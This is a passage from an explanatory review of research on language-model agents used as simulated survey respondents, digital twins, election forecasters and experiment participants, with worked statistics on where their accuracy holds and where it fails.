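| Ideological sorting | How strongly attitudes follow left-right ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Effect-size inflation | Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
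| Hyper-rationality | Excess of money-maximising choices in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

Park and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between demographic agents and people the richer data closed. For variance compression, demographic agents scored 0.70 and people 1, a gap of 0.30. Interviews and surveys raised the agents' score from 0.70 to 0.87, which closed 57% of the gap. Across the eight distortions, the median share of the gap closed was 53.5% for the agents with both interviews and surveys and 69% for the fine-tuned model.

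Neither method closed any of the gap in hyper-rationality, which these medians do not show. The measure is rather narrow, since it counts only errors towards the choice that earns the player most. In the prisoner's dilemma, 98% of demographic agents cooperated, compared with 64% of people. Interviews and surveys brought the agents down to 70%. The measure does not count this large improvement, because cooperating too much is an error away from the choice that earns the player most.

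The remaining distortions could still mislead a researcher who, for example, used the interview agents to decide how many people an experiment needs. Excluding one experiment where people showed almost no effect, the agents' exaggerated effects would call for 3 to 20 people per group, while the effects in real people call for 21 to 145. The fine-tuned model achieved its seemingly perfect median of 1.0 after training on other participants' responses to the same experiments, and in one of the five it still predicted no effect where people showed a clear one.

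The earlier versions' claim that interviews narrowed the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups is also weaker in the fourth version. On the General Social Survey, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups shrank from 7.9 points for demographic agents to 5.2 for agents with both sources, but interviews alone made no clear difference. The gap between racial groups was larger with interviews (3.6 points) than with demographic facts (1.8).

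### Digital twins and new questions

Peng and colleagues tested agents on questions further from the material in their prompts. They used the Twin-2K-500 panel, whose members had already answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Digital twins of these members had done well in an earlier test. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 members of the panel took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or views on hiring by algorithm. The team registered the studies and outcomes in advance, and gave the same questions to the twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

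Most answers were on a scale, so a twin's answer could be close without matching the person's. Accuracy was 1 minus the difference between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
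| Model with no description | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of about 75% is only about 12 percentage points better than the 63% that random answers score. The difference between the twins and the demographic agents was not statistically significant. The correlation improved with the longer prompts but was still low at 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

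### How accuracy can be high and correlation low

When most people give the same answer, an agent can often match the person it is modelled on without any information about that person. Suppose 90 of 100 people answer yes to a question and 10 answer no. If their agents also give 90 yeses and 10 noes, but most of the noes come from the wrong agents, at least 80 agents still give the same answer as their person.

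| | Agent says yes | Agent says no |
|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 82 | 8 |
| Person says no | 8 | 2 |

The agents give the right answer for 84 of the 100 people and match the total number of yes answers exactly. The correlation is (82 × 2 − 8 × 8) / √(90 × 10 × 90 × 10), which is 100 / 900, or 0.11. Anyone who used these agents to find the ten people who said no would contact two of them and eight people who said yes. If every agent said yes, accuracy would rise to 90%, but the agents would be no help in finding the people who said no.

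Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic agents might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

The result also depends on whether the correlation is calculated across people or across traits. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people, one question at a time. The personality figures in the study of 1,052 Americans were calculated across traits, one person at a time, so an agent could score well partly by giving high ratings to the traits that most people rate highly. The difference can be large. In the economic games, the interview agents' correlation was 0.48 across the five games for each person, but only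 0.11 across people within each game. On that second, stricter measure, people's own retest correlation was 0.44.

### Five distortions in the twins

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' errors and named five distortions.

Insufficient individuation means the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers were on average 0.252 away from those of the people they represented, but only 0.175 away from those of the model with no description and 0.132 away from those of the demographic agents. The team calls this stereotyping, because the twins seemed to rely on a few demographic facts despite having hundreds of other answers.

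The twins showed representation bias, tending to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They also showed ideological biases, including some outside the usual left-right divide. They expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm.

The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, has a broader meaning here than in the economic games. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly where people got them wrong, and they failed to show some well-known human biases. They did show people's tendency to stay with whatever option they get by default, but only in a classic experiment, where the effect was strong, and not in a newly designed one. This suggests that they had learned the effect from published research. A test that reuses famous experiments can therefore make agents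 look more human than they are.

Park and colleagues checked their agents for the same five distortions and got better results on some of them. Agents given interviews or survey answers matched their own person on 70% to 73% of questions, and matched the model with no description on only 64% to 67%. Results on stereotyping were mixed. Agents given both interviews and survey answers agreed more with the person than with the demographic agent, but those given only one of the two agreed slightly more with the demographic agent.

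The choice of model probably explains little of the difference between the two studies. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation under any settings was 0.23. The questions probably matter more. Those in the General Social Survey cover subjects that also come up in a long interview or in the rest of the survey, whereas the 19 new studies often covered subjects on which the twins' prompts contained little relevant information. Even a conventional program that had the same background data and learned from 650 people's real answers to a new question stayed below a correlation of 0.29.

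The twins matched the correlation that this program reached with about 180 real answers, so they could help someone rank people before asking them anything. They were much less useful for estimating the average answer. On a typical question, the twins' average was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculated that a researcher could expect to come about as close by asking ten people.

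## Can simulated respondents predict polls and elections?

A poll only has to get the totals right, so simulated respondents could be useful to pollsters even if they often misjudge individuals. In 2023 researchers reported an early success in simulating votes in past American elections. Harder tests in 2025 and 2026 produced worse results. Simulated respondents came close to real polls on a few questions that pollsters ask often, but made much larger errors on newer subjects and within subgroups. In the 2026 Senate elections, a simulation by the survey company Verasight was less accurate than the polling averages.

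### Early tests on past elections

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could predict how people voted. They gave it descriptions of thousands of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, and had it supply each person's choice in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) reports that the model's answers matched people's actual choices 90% of the time.

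*AI-generated survey data*, a researcher's notes on such studies, reports the result as correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. These are tetrachoric correlations, which assume that a choice between two candidates reflects an underlying leaning that can be weak or strong. The share of votes that match is lower. If each candidate has half the votes, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, so a correlation of 0.90 means that about 86% of votes match, and 0.94 means about 89%.

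Sun and colleagues (2024) then got similarly close results for the 2020 election without individual records, by drawing each simulated voter's traits at random from the mix found in a group. About 200 simulated voters were enough for a stable estimate, and Joe Biden's share had a standard deviation of only 0.46 points between runs. The method is therefore repeatable, though its results could still be wrong in the same way each time.

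Other researchers soon identified weaknesses. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that such techniques worked much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on personas and report their feelings towards social and political groups. The answers varied far less than those of real respondents, and the same prompt gave different results when repeated over a three-month period. A company can change the model behind its product at any time, so a pollster who relies on that product may be unable to repeat an earlier poll.

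The models used in all this work are now several generations old. Newer models might have solved these problems, but better models worsen another flaw in the early tests.

### Remembering a result or predicting it

Suppose a researcher asks a model in 2026 how a 50-year-old plumber in Arizona voted in 2024. The model's training text probably includes the county returns, exit polls by age and education, and many articles on why people like the plumber voted as they did. The model could therefore answer well and still be useless for predicting the next election. This problem, called training-data leakage, affects any backtest (a test on events that have already happened). Verasight points out that a backtest cannot separate a model's skill at predicting results from its memory of them.

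A researcher's knowledge of the outcome can also influence the simulation. Someone who knows that a candidate won by three points can keep rewording the prompt until the simulation produces a three-point win.

In an out-of-sample test, the researcher avoids both problems by fixing the forecast before the election takes place or the survey results are published. Along with its Senate forecasts, Verasight generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before the study was published.

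Pollsters can look up figures that others have already measured, so they need simulated respondents to predict results that the model could not have memorized.

### The same people, real and simulated

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published six reports on simulated respondents since 2025. For the first, it gave a model the demographic traits and party of 1,500 people who had answered a survey, and asked it how each would respond to three of its questions. Each simulated respondent was based on a real one, and Verasight weighted both samples identically, so sampling error could not explain the differences between the simulated and real answers.

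FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes results from five OpenAI models used to simulate poll respondents. Errors ranged from 4 to 23 points across models for approval of President Trump and the "generic ballot", a standard question about which party's candidate for Congress a person would vote for. The best model came within about 4 points of the real figure for Trump approval, but it almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. Errors averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and were as large as 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump.

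The errors for individuals were even larger. In a later report in the series, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) recall that the model classified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as supporters. The remaining, less familiar question was whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes, and the model put the wrong side ahead.

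In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) tried to reduce the model's errors by also giving it records of whether each person had voted in 2024 and the person's real opinion of Trump's tariffs. They also told the model to reason step by step, and tested the newer GPT-5.

Of the four versions compared, a different one was best on each of three questions. The version with the most information was the best on the generic ballot, within one point of the survey, but the worst on Trump approval. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status, a version with all the additions missed by 11.3 points. Adding attitudes made the simulated answers match individual respondents more closely but did not correct the totals.

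These results suggest that adjusting a simulation until it reproduces an election may make it less accurate on other questions. Without a real survey on those questions, nobody would notice.

True and relevant information can make a prediction worse. A conventional statistical model estimates from survey data how strongly people's views on tariffs predict their approval of the president. The language model had not been fitted to such data, so it could give the tariff answer far too much weight or too little.

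Simulated respondents were most accurate on politics. Verasight's third report found much larger errors on market research questions, such as whether people knew a brand, than on political ones. For the fourth report, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then put them to 2,000 adults and their simulated counterparts. Across 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share choosing each option was off by an average of 14.5 points, with averages of 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care.

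The simulation was off by 2.5 points on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, but by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. Morris and Leff explain the difference by how well a person's party and background predict the answer. The personas included each person's 2024 vote, which predicts well what someone thinks of a protest movement but not whether a doctor has ever treated them badly.

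The model did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of these averages. One asked which animals the respondent could beat in an unarmed fight, from a house cat to a velociraptor. Across all such questions, the model never picked 24 of the 77 options. Real people had chosen one of these 40% of the time.

### A simulated poll built from census data

In June 2026, Morris, Leff and Enns reported on THESEUS, their attempt to build the strongest simulated poll they could. The program drew 1,000 adult citizens from anonymous census records instead of copying the respondents to a particular survey. The records give details such as age, income and education but not politics, so the team used about 15,000 of Verasight's real interviews to train statistical models that predicted each simulated person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances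 and source of news.

For each of 16 questions, GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each agent was to give each answer. For example, it might give an agent a 65% chance of approving of Trump, a 30% chance of disapproving and a 5% chance of not knowing. The program weighted the agents to match the population and added up the probabilities. The table shows the average error across the answer options for some of the questions.

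| Question | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress (generic ballot) | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Approval of new tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Considering a candidate from a new party | 10.1 |
| Taxes, spending and the federal deficit | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

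The first two results are impressive because, on both questions, THESEUS came close to the error that chance alone gives a real poll of 1,000 people. Such a poll interviews only some of the public, so its estimate for an answer that half the population gives will miss by about 1.3 points on average. Morris and colleagues estimated this "sampling floor" by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from their real interviews.

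Across all 16 questions, though, the average error was 6.6 points. The strike in Venezuela happened after the model's training, so the model had no information about it. The budget question was hard because it asked people to weigh tax cuts against social spending and debt, and party loyalty only partly determines their answers.

Raising the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the agents made the same mistakes.

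The team also had the model reason about each agent's politics and background before answering, which cut the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude made almost no difference, which suggests that the two models share many errors. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the model used the news as a guide to what every agent should think, and the agents became more alike.

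Some of the improvement over the first report came from information that people supplied. The earlier simulations had produced hardly any "don't know" answers, so the THESEUS prompt specifies how common they should be, for example 2% to 5% on presidential approval and 18% to 35% on obscure policies. These figures may be sensible, but because they are in the prompt, the simulation is not an independent measure of how many people have no opinion. The method is also meant to save pollsters the cost of interviews, but this simulation started with 15,000 interviews, which would cost roughly $65,000 to $70,000 to collect on Verasight's panel.

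### How good totals can hide bad subgroups

THESEUS was less accurate within each party than for the country as a whole. Its average error was 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were both more moderate than real ones.

Such errors can cancel out. In this invented example, the two parties are the same size.

| Approve of the president | Real | Simulated |
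|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 6% | 20% |
| Republicans | 88% | 74% |
| Both together | 47% | 47% |

The total is exactly right, but the estimate for each party is off by 14 points. This would be good enough for a newspaper that wanted only the headline figure, but a campaign checking whether it was losing its own supporters would wrongly conclude that Republicans were defecting in large numbers.

The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, also found serious subgroup errors when it compared digital twins with the kind of high-quality survey it runs, in September 2026. Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also depended on which AI model was used.

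Some errors went in a different direction from Verasight's. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues report that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. THESEUS, by contrast, made the parties too similar.

Both errors can arise from the way a program turns a model's probabilities into answers. A program that always takes the most likely answer makes a group look unanimous. Averaging the probabilities, as THESEUS did, avoids this. But if 80% of Republicans support a policy and the model gives each simulated Republican only a 65% chance of supporting it, the average will be too low, at 65%. This may not fully explain the two sets of results, but it means a pollster cannot assume that simulated groups are always too far apart, or always too close together,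 and correct for it.

### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight's sixth report, published on 18 November 2026, tested simulated respondents on 14 competitive US Senate races that had not yet taken place. For each state, the team drew 1,000 personas from a table of about 21 million combinations of traits. The team had adjusted this table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for how many Americans identify with each party. A model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

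The team froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. Using same-day averages was fair to the simulation because later polls would have reflected later news. Verasight scored both against the preliminary results as of 5 November, two days after the vote. The third row of the table is derived from the two above it.

| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
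|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error without the lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the gap between the two main candidates' vote shares. If a forecast has a candidate winning 52% to 48% but the candidate loses 48% to 52%, each share is off by 4 points and the margin by 8. An 8.3-point error in the margin therefore corresponds to an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share.

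The third row separates a lean shared by all the races from errors that differ from state to state. The squared root-mean-square error equals the squared average lean plus the squared remaining error, so the simulation's remaining error is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0. The simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in squared error between it and the polls. Once the lean is removed, their errors are fairly close.

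Part of the simulation's accuracy also came from past election results. A state's 2024 vote is a good predictor of its 2026 vote, and the table included the 2024 results before the language model made any estimates.

The simulated voters got the direction of most demographic divides right. Their subgroup figures correlated at 0.79 with those from the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of real voters. But the simulated divides were too small, and the errors were largest for young voters, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Campaigns put a lot of effort into winning over or turning out these groups.

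### How much the Senate test can settle

Fourteen races are too few to rank two methods with confidence. The polls predicted one more winner correctly than the simulation did, and a different result in one close race could have reversed that. Coin tosses would pick nine or more of the fourteen winners about 21% of the time.

The errors in the margin are more informative, but they are also uncertain. If the misses in the 14 races were independent and normally distributed, the 8.3-point error would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the 6.4-point error would have one of about 1.1. Both are large relative to the 1.9-point difference between the two errors.

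The misses were not independent, so 14 states do not provide 14 separate tests. A late national swing to the Democrats, for example, would have made most of the forecasts too Republican at once. The same surprises affected both the simulation and the polls, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone, but one election cannot show how often the polls would be more accurate.

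Verasight has a commercial reason to prefer this result, since its business depends on clients paying for human answers. Pew has a similar stake. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) lists among Pew's commitments that "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." A company that sells simulations might have worked harder on the forecasts or built a better system. But Verasight documented its method and froze its forecasts, and anyone can look up who won. Its team also called the simulation's June results on Trump approval and the generic ballot "genuinely impressive".

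The polls did not do very well either. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, had explained before the vote why they might struggle. People are bad at predicting whether they will vote, especially in midterm elections, when turnout is often lower. Cheap online polls also attract fake respondents, some of them run by AI, which particularly distorts estimates for young people and Hispanic adults.

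Simulated respondents do not avoid these difficulties. A simulation also has to predict who will vote. THESEUS missed real people's stated likelihood of voting by 4.3 points, and that figure does not account for people who say they will vote but don't. If a simulation takes its personas' attitudes from online surveys, fake respondents in those surveys will also distort its results.

### A simulated poll for the House

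*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Amsterdam, used a more elaborate design to simulate voters for the 2026 House elections. It based its agents on research into how people answer survey questions. Each agent had an invented biography and memories of major events, and some also received news. The language model worked through a series of reasoning steps before determining whether the agent would vote and for whom. The team then used a statistical model to turn one week of answers into estimates for the country and each district.

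The simulated voters favoured the Democrats by 18.7 points, while the polling average had them ahead by 8.7. Simpler agents with only demographic traits had favoured the Democrats less than the polls did, so the richer design moved the estimate towards the polls but overshot them by 10 points. Agents randomly assigned to receive news favoured the Democrats more than those without it, though the uncertainty was large. Jonaitis and colleagues count "leftward bias" among the unsolved problems and do not regard the comparison as a conclusive test of accuracy.

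Poll averages can be wrong, and the Senate polls underestimated the Democrats by 3.8 points. If the House polls had made the same error, the true Democratic lead would have been 12.5 points, and the House simulation would still have overstated it by about 6 points. Verasight's Senate simulation, by contrast, was 5.7 points too favourable to the Republicans. Pollsters can sometimes correct for a lean that stays the same from one poll to the next, but these two simulations of the same electorate probably leaned in opposite directions.

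## Can simulated people predict the effect of a message or programme?

A health ministry choosing between vaccination leaflets needs to know how much each one would change what people do. Researchers call this change a treatment effect, whereas a poll estimates a level, such as the share of people who support a policy. To measure a treatment effect, researchers show the leaflet to one randomly chosen group, show nothing to another, and compare the two. A simulation can make the same comparison with simulated people. In survey experiments, simulations have been good at telling stronger effects from weaker ones but have exaggerated their size. They have done worse at predicting real behaviour and outcomes among people who influence each other.

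### Levels and effects

Suppose that in a trial, 40% of people who get no leaflet book a vaccination, compared with 44% of people who get the leaflet. The leaflet's effect is 4 percentage points. The table shows this trial and two invented simulations of it.

| | No leaflet | Leaflet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| Simulation A | 55% | 59% | 4 points |
| Simulation B | 39% | 47% | 8 points |

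The error in an estimated effect is the error in the treated group minus the error in the untreated group. The agents in simulation A are too favourable to vaccination by 15 points in both groups, so the errors cancel. Simulation B is never more than 3 points off, which would be excellent for a poll, but it doubles the effect. Its result is 3 points too high in the treated group and 1 point too low in the untreated group, so it overstates the effect by 4 points.

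A simulation that is useless for polling could therefore still help the ministry choose a leaflet. But if 98% of the agents book a vaccination without seeing a leaflet, no leaflet can raise the simulated booking rate by more than 2 percentage points.

### Classic experiments with simulated participants

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had early GPT models play the participants in well-known experiments. In one of these, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and neither player gets anything if the second rejects the offer. People usually turn down very low offers even though this costs them money. The team varied the offer across 10,000 pairs of names, such as Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang. The largest of the five models accepted higher offers more often, much as people do. The smaller models accepted high and low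 offers at about the same rate.

The team also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. In the original, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants. With only 40 people in the original, chance could easily explain the gap. A bigger problem is that the models' training data almost certainly included accounts of the experiment, so the team also wrote a new obedience scenario.

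The fourth experiment showed that simulated people can be too accurate. When many real people guess a quantity, their guesses vary widely, but the median is often close to the truth. In 1907 Francis Galton reported 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median was within 1% of the true weight, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. In the newest models Aher and colleagues tried, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to every question, even for the melting point of aluminium. The researchers call this the "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that training models to be truthful causes it.

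Agents that don't make common human mistakes would be poor subjects for testing an information campaign, because a leaflet that corrects a mistake has no effect on agents that never make it.

### Seventy survey experiments

For their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. They needed a large collection because a few famous experiments cannot establish how well a model would predict a new one. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance. Together, the experiments included 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants.

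The team gave GPT-4 a description of each hypothetical American, the message that person would see and the question they would answer. It then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as in an experiment with people. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. For studies that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, the correlation was 0.90, so the accuracy did not come only from memorised results.

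*Nature* published a revised version in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained strong, including for the unpublished studies and with models that anyone can download. The revision makes a slightly more modest comparison with people, reporting that the model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who did not take part in the study.

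The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation can still be high, because doubling every prediction doesn't change it. But a charity that expected to win over 800 of 10,000 people would win over only 400, at twice the planned cost per person. The agents in the study of 1,052 Americans also exaggerated effects, so an experiment planned from their responses would include too few people. If the predicted effect is twice the real one, the planned sample will be a quarter of the size needed, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

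Halving every prediction would correct the exaggeration only if it were always twofold, and nobody can know whether it is twofold for a new kind of message without testing some of those messages on people.

The *Nature* version also covers 15 megastudies, large trials that each test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower for these, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One likely reason is that the 70 experiments covered very different subjects, so a model could score well by recognising which opinions shift easily. In a megastudy, the model has to rank many attempts to change the same thing, which is closer to the ministry's problem with its leaflets.

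Field experiments differ even more from surveys, because they observe people in everyday life. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the results of 276 of them with 78% accuracy. Their method was notably less accurate for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics publications, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

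### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Someone planning a new campaign has no real effect to compare with the simulated one, but can check whether the agents' ordinary answers look like people's. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check is a good substitute. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 climate interventions, such as writing a letter to future generations, or no intervention. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and behaviour in a task that could get up to eight trees planted.

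Three small language models predicted each participant's answers from that person's profile. Their errors for individual participants were 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as those of conventional statistical models fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But their errors for the treatment effects were about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the conventional models.

A prompt that included the real answers of six similar people produced the most realistic answers from all three language models, but it increased the error in the predicted effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, it raised the error of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the models reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but anyone selecting prompts for realism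 would have had little reason to pick it.

Simulated behaviour also followed attitudes too closely. Belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at only 0.11 among people, but at 0.39 among agents given the basic prompt. A simulation like this will overestimate the effect of a message that changes people's beliefs but not their behaviour. The test used cheap models that are now old, and all its experiments concerned climate. The size of the errors may therefore differ with other models or topics, but the distinction between levels and effects applies to any model.

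### When the treatment changes the person

Random assignment works because people's circumstances are set before the experiment. Showing a shopper a higher price doesn't change their income or the price of the rival brand on the shelf. A simulated shopper has only the details in the prompt. The model infers the rest from those details, including the price, so a higher price may also change the income or rival price it assumes.

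Gui and Toubia (2023) examined this problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, using 40 supermarket products priced from zero to twice the normal level. They first asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in missing facts about the situation. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost. These prices do rise together in records from real shops, but an experiment should hold the other prices fixed, because a high price seems reasonable to a shopper if everything else is expensive too.

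Gui and Toubia then compared simulated purchases with the answers of about 1,000 Americans. The Americans became less willing to buy as the price rose, whereas the simulated shoppers first became more willing, then less.

In the notation of causal inference, the experimenter wants P(purchase | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price. Text about ordinary life mostly reflects P(purchase | price), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be at that level. A prompt that mentions only a price could mean either. Gui and Toubia point out that because the two questions have different answers, no model, however good, can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

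Specifying more facts in the prompt is only a partial remedy. Adding demographic details helped, but when the prompt for Coca-Cola also stated a competitor's price, the agents bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often do not check the competitor's price. In another test, Gui and Toubia expanded each person's description from 14 facts to 30, and the error fell at first, then rose again.

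Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random from a given range worked better. This reduced the error in every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. In GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large. With further training on people's answers about other products, it fell to 0.11. The new prompt also told the model to act as an expert on customers instead of a customer, so the information about randomisation may not explain all of the improvement.

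The same problem can arise with a conversation. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, imagine a test of two health coaches in which every agent starts as a 30-year-old man. If one coach uses technical language, the model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete would. Suppose that 90% of athletes and 30% of inactive men would exercise next week, whichever coach they had. If the model plays the technical coach's clients as athletes 80% of the time and the other coach's clients as athletes 40% of the time, the simulated rates of exercise will be 78% and 54%. The technical coach appears to raise the rate by 24 percentage points, even though the choice of coach has no effect.

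Lin and colleagues detect such drift by asking the agents about something the treatment cannot change, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two groups, the groups no longer represent the same people. The team found substantial differences in most tests. In one test, the two oldest and smallest models hardly drifted, perhaps because they were worse at inferring a coherent person from the conversation, in which case better models may drift more.

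Adding general facts, such as region and income, to the persona sometimes increased the drift, while adding facts closely related to the treatment and the outcome often reduced it.

### From individuals to groups

Many programmes depend on how people respond to one another. A fine for littering, for instance, may work partly because neighbours start to disapprove. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting the direction of an effect in 30 tasks based on classic social experiments: asking a model directly, and having agents running on that model act out the experiment.

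Their score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. The best of eight models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when asked directly (92% right, 7% wrong). In the simulations it scored 0.453 (66% right, 21% wrong, and no effect in the rest). The other seven models also did worse in the simulations.

Zheng and colleagues explain the gap with a scheme from the sociologist James Coleman, in which social conditions shape what individuals believe and want, these lead to actions, and the actions combine into a group outcome. Even if the agents' beliefs are right, errors can arise in how they act or in how their actions combine.

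Their first example concerns the step from beliefs to actions. A programme raises the share of people who believe that cooperation is in their interest from one quarter to three quarters. Everyone who believes this cooperates and no one else does, so cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. The simulated agents hold the same beliefs as the people, but they always cooperate because their training has made them helpful. Their cooperation rate is 100% with or without the programme, so the programme seems to have no effect.

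The second example concerns the step from individual actions to the group's outcome. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, and then choose again, hoping to match. The first player always repeats their own first choice. If the second player also does this, the two match half the time. The treatment lets the second player see the first player's choice. People copy it and always match, which raises the match rate by 50 percentage points. The agents choose the opposite and never match, which lowers it by 50 points. Yet each agent, like each person, still chooses 0 and 1 equally often, so checking individual choices would not reveal the error.

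A "bias cascade" is the build-up of such errors from step to step. If this explanation is right, simulations should do worse when more steps separate the treatment from the outcome, and they did. Averaged over the eight models, the score was 0.533 for markets, reputation and labour, but only 0.011 for networks and communication, the field closest to tests of platform rules. Giving the agents GLM-5.3's own prediction raised that model's score only to 0.520, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the instruction telling agents to play a role moved the score between 0.220 and 0.593.

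The evidence for the cascade is indirect, since the team counted the steps by hand and could not observe where each error arose. The gap between knowledge and simulation may also be smaller than it looks. Classic experiments appear in textbooks, so the direct answers may come partly from recall. The scoring also counts any simulated difference above one ten-billionth as an effect, so random noise around zero can be marked as a wrong answer.

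Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had more success with small groups. They simulated three foreign-policy experiments, one of which tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. Participants decided alone, as a group of equals, or as a leader with advisers. The simulated effects had the right direction for individuals in all three experiments and for groups in five of the six comparisons, though their sizes were often wrong. However, discussion had not significantly reduced the effects found among individuals in the original experiments, so a simulation could predict the group results correctly without simulating the discussion well.

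### Ranking messages or estimating their effects

Simulations are safer to use for ranking messages than for estimating the size of their effects, because exaggerating every effect equally doesn't change the order. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to screen ideas before a study with people, and Zhu and colleagues propose using them to choose which treatments to test.

The order can still be wrong if the simulation exaggerates some effects more than others. Suppose one leaflet has a real effect of 4 points and a simulated effect of 5, while another has a real effect of 2 and a simulated effect of 7. This could happen if the second leaflet led the model to simulate more receptive readers. A ranking also always puts a leaflet first, even when none of them works or all of them put people off.

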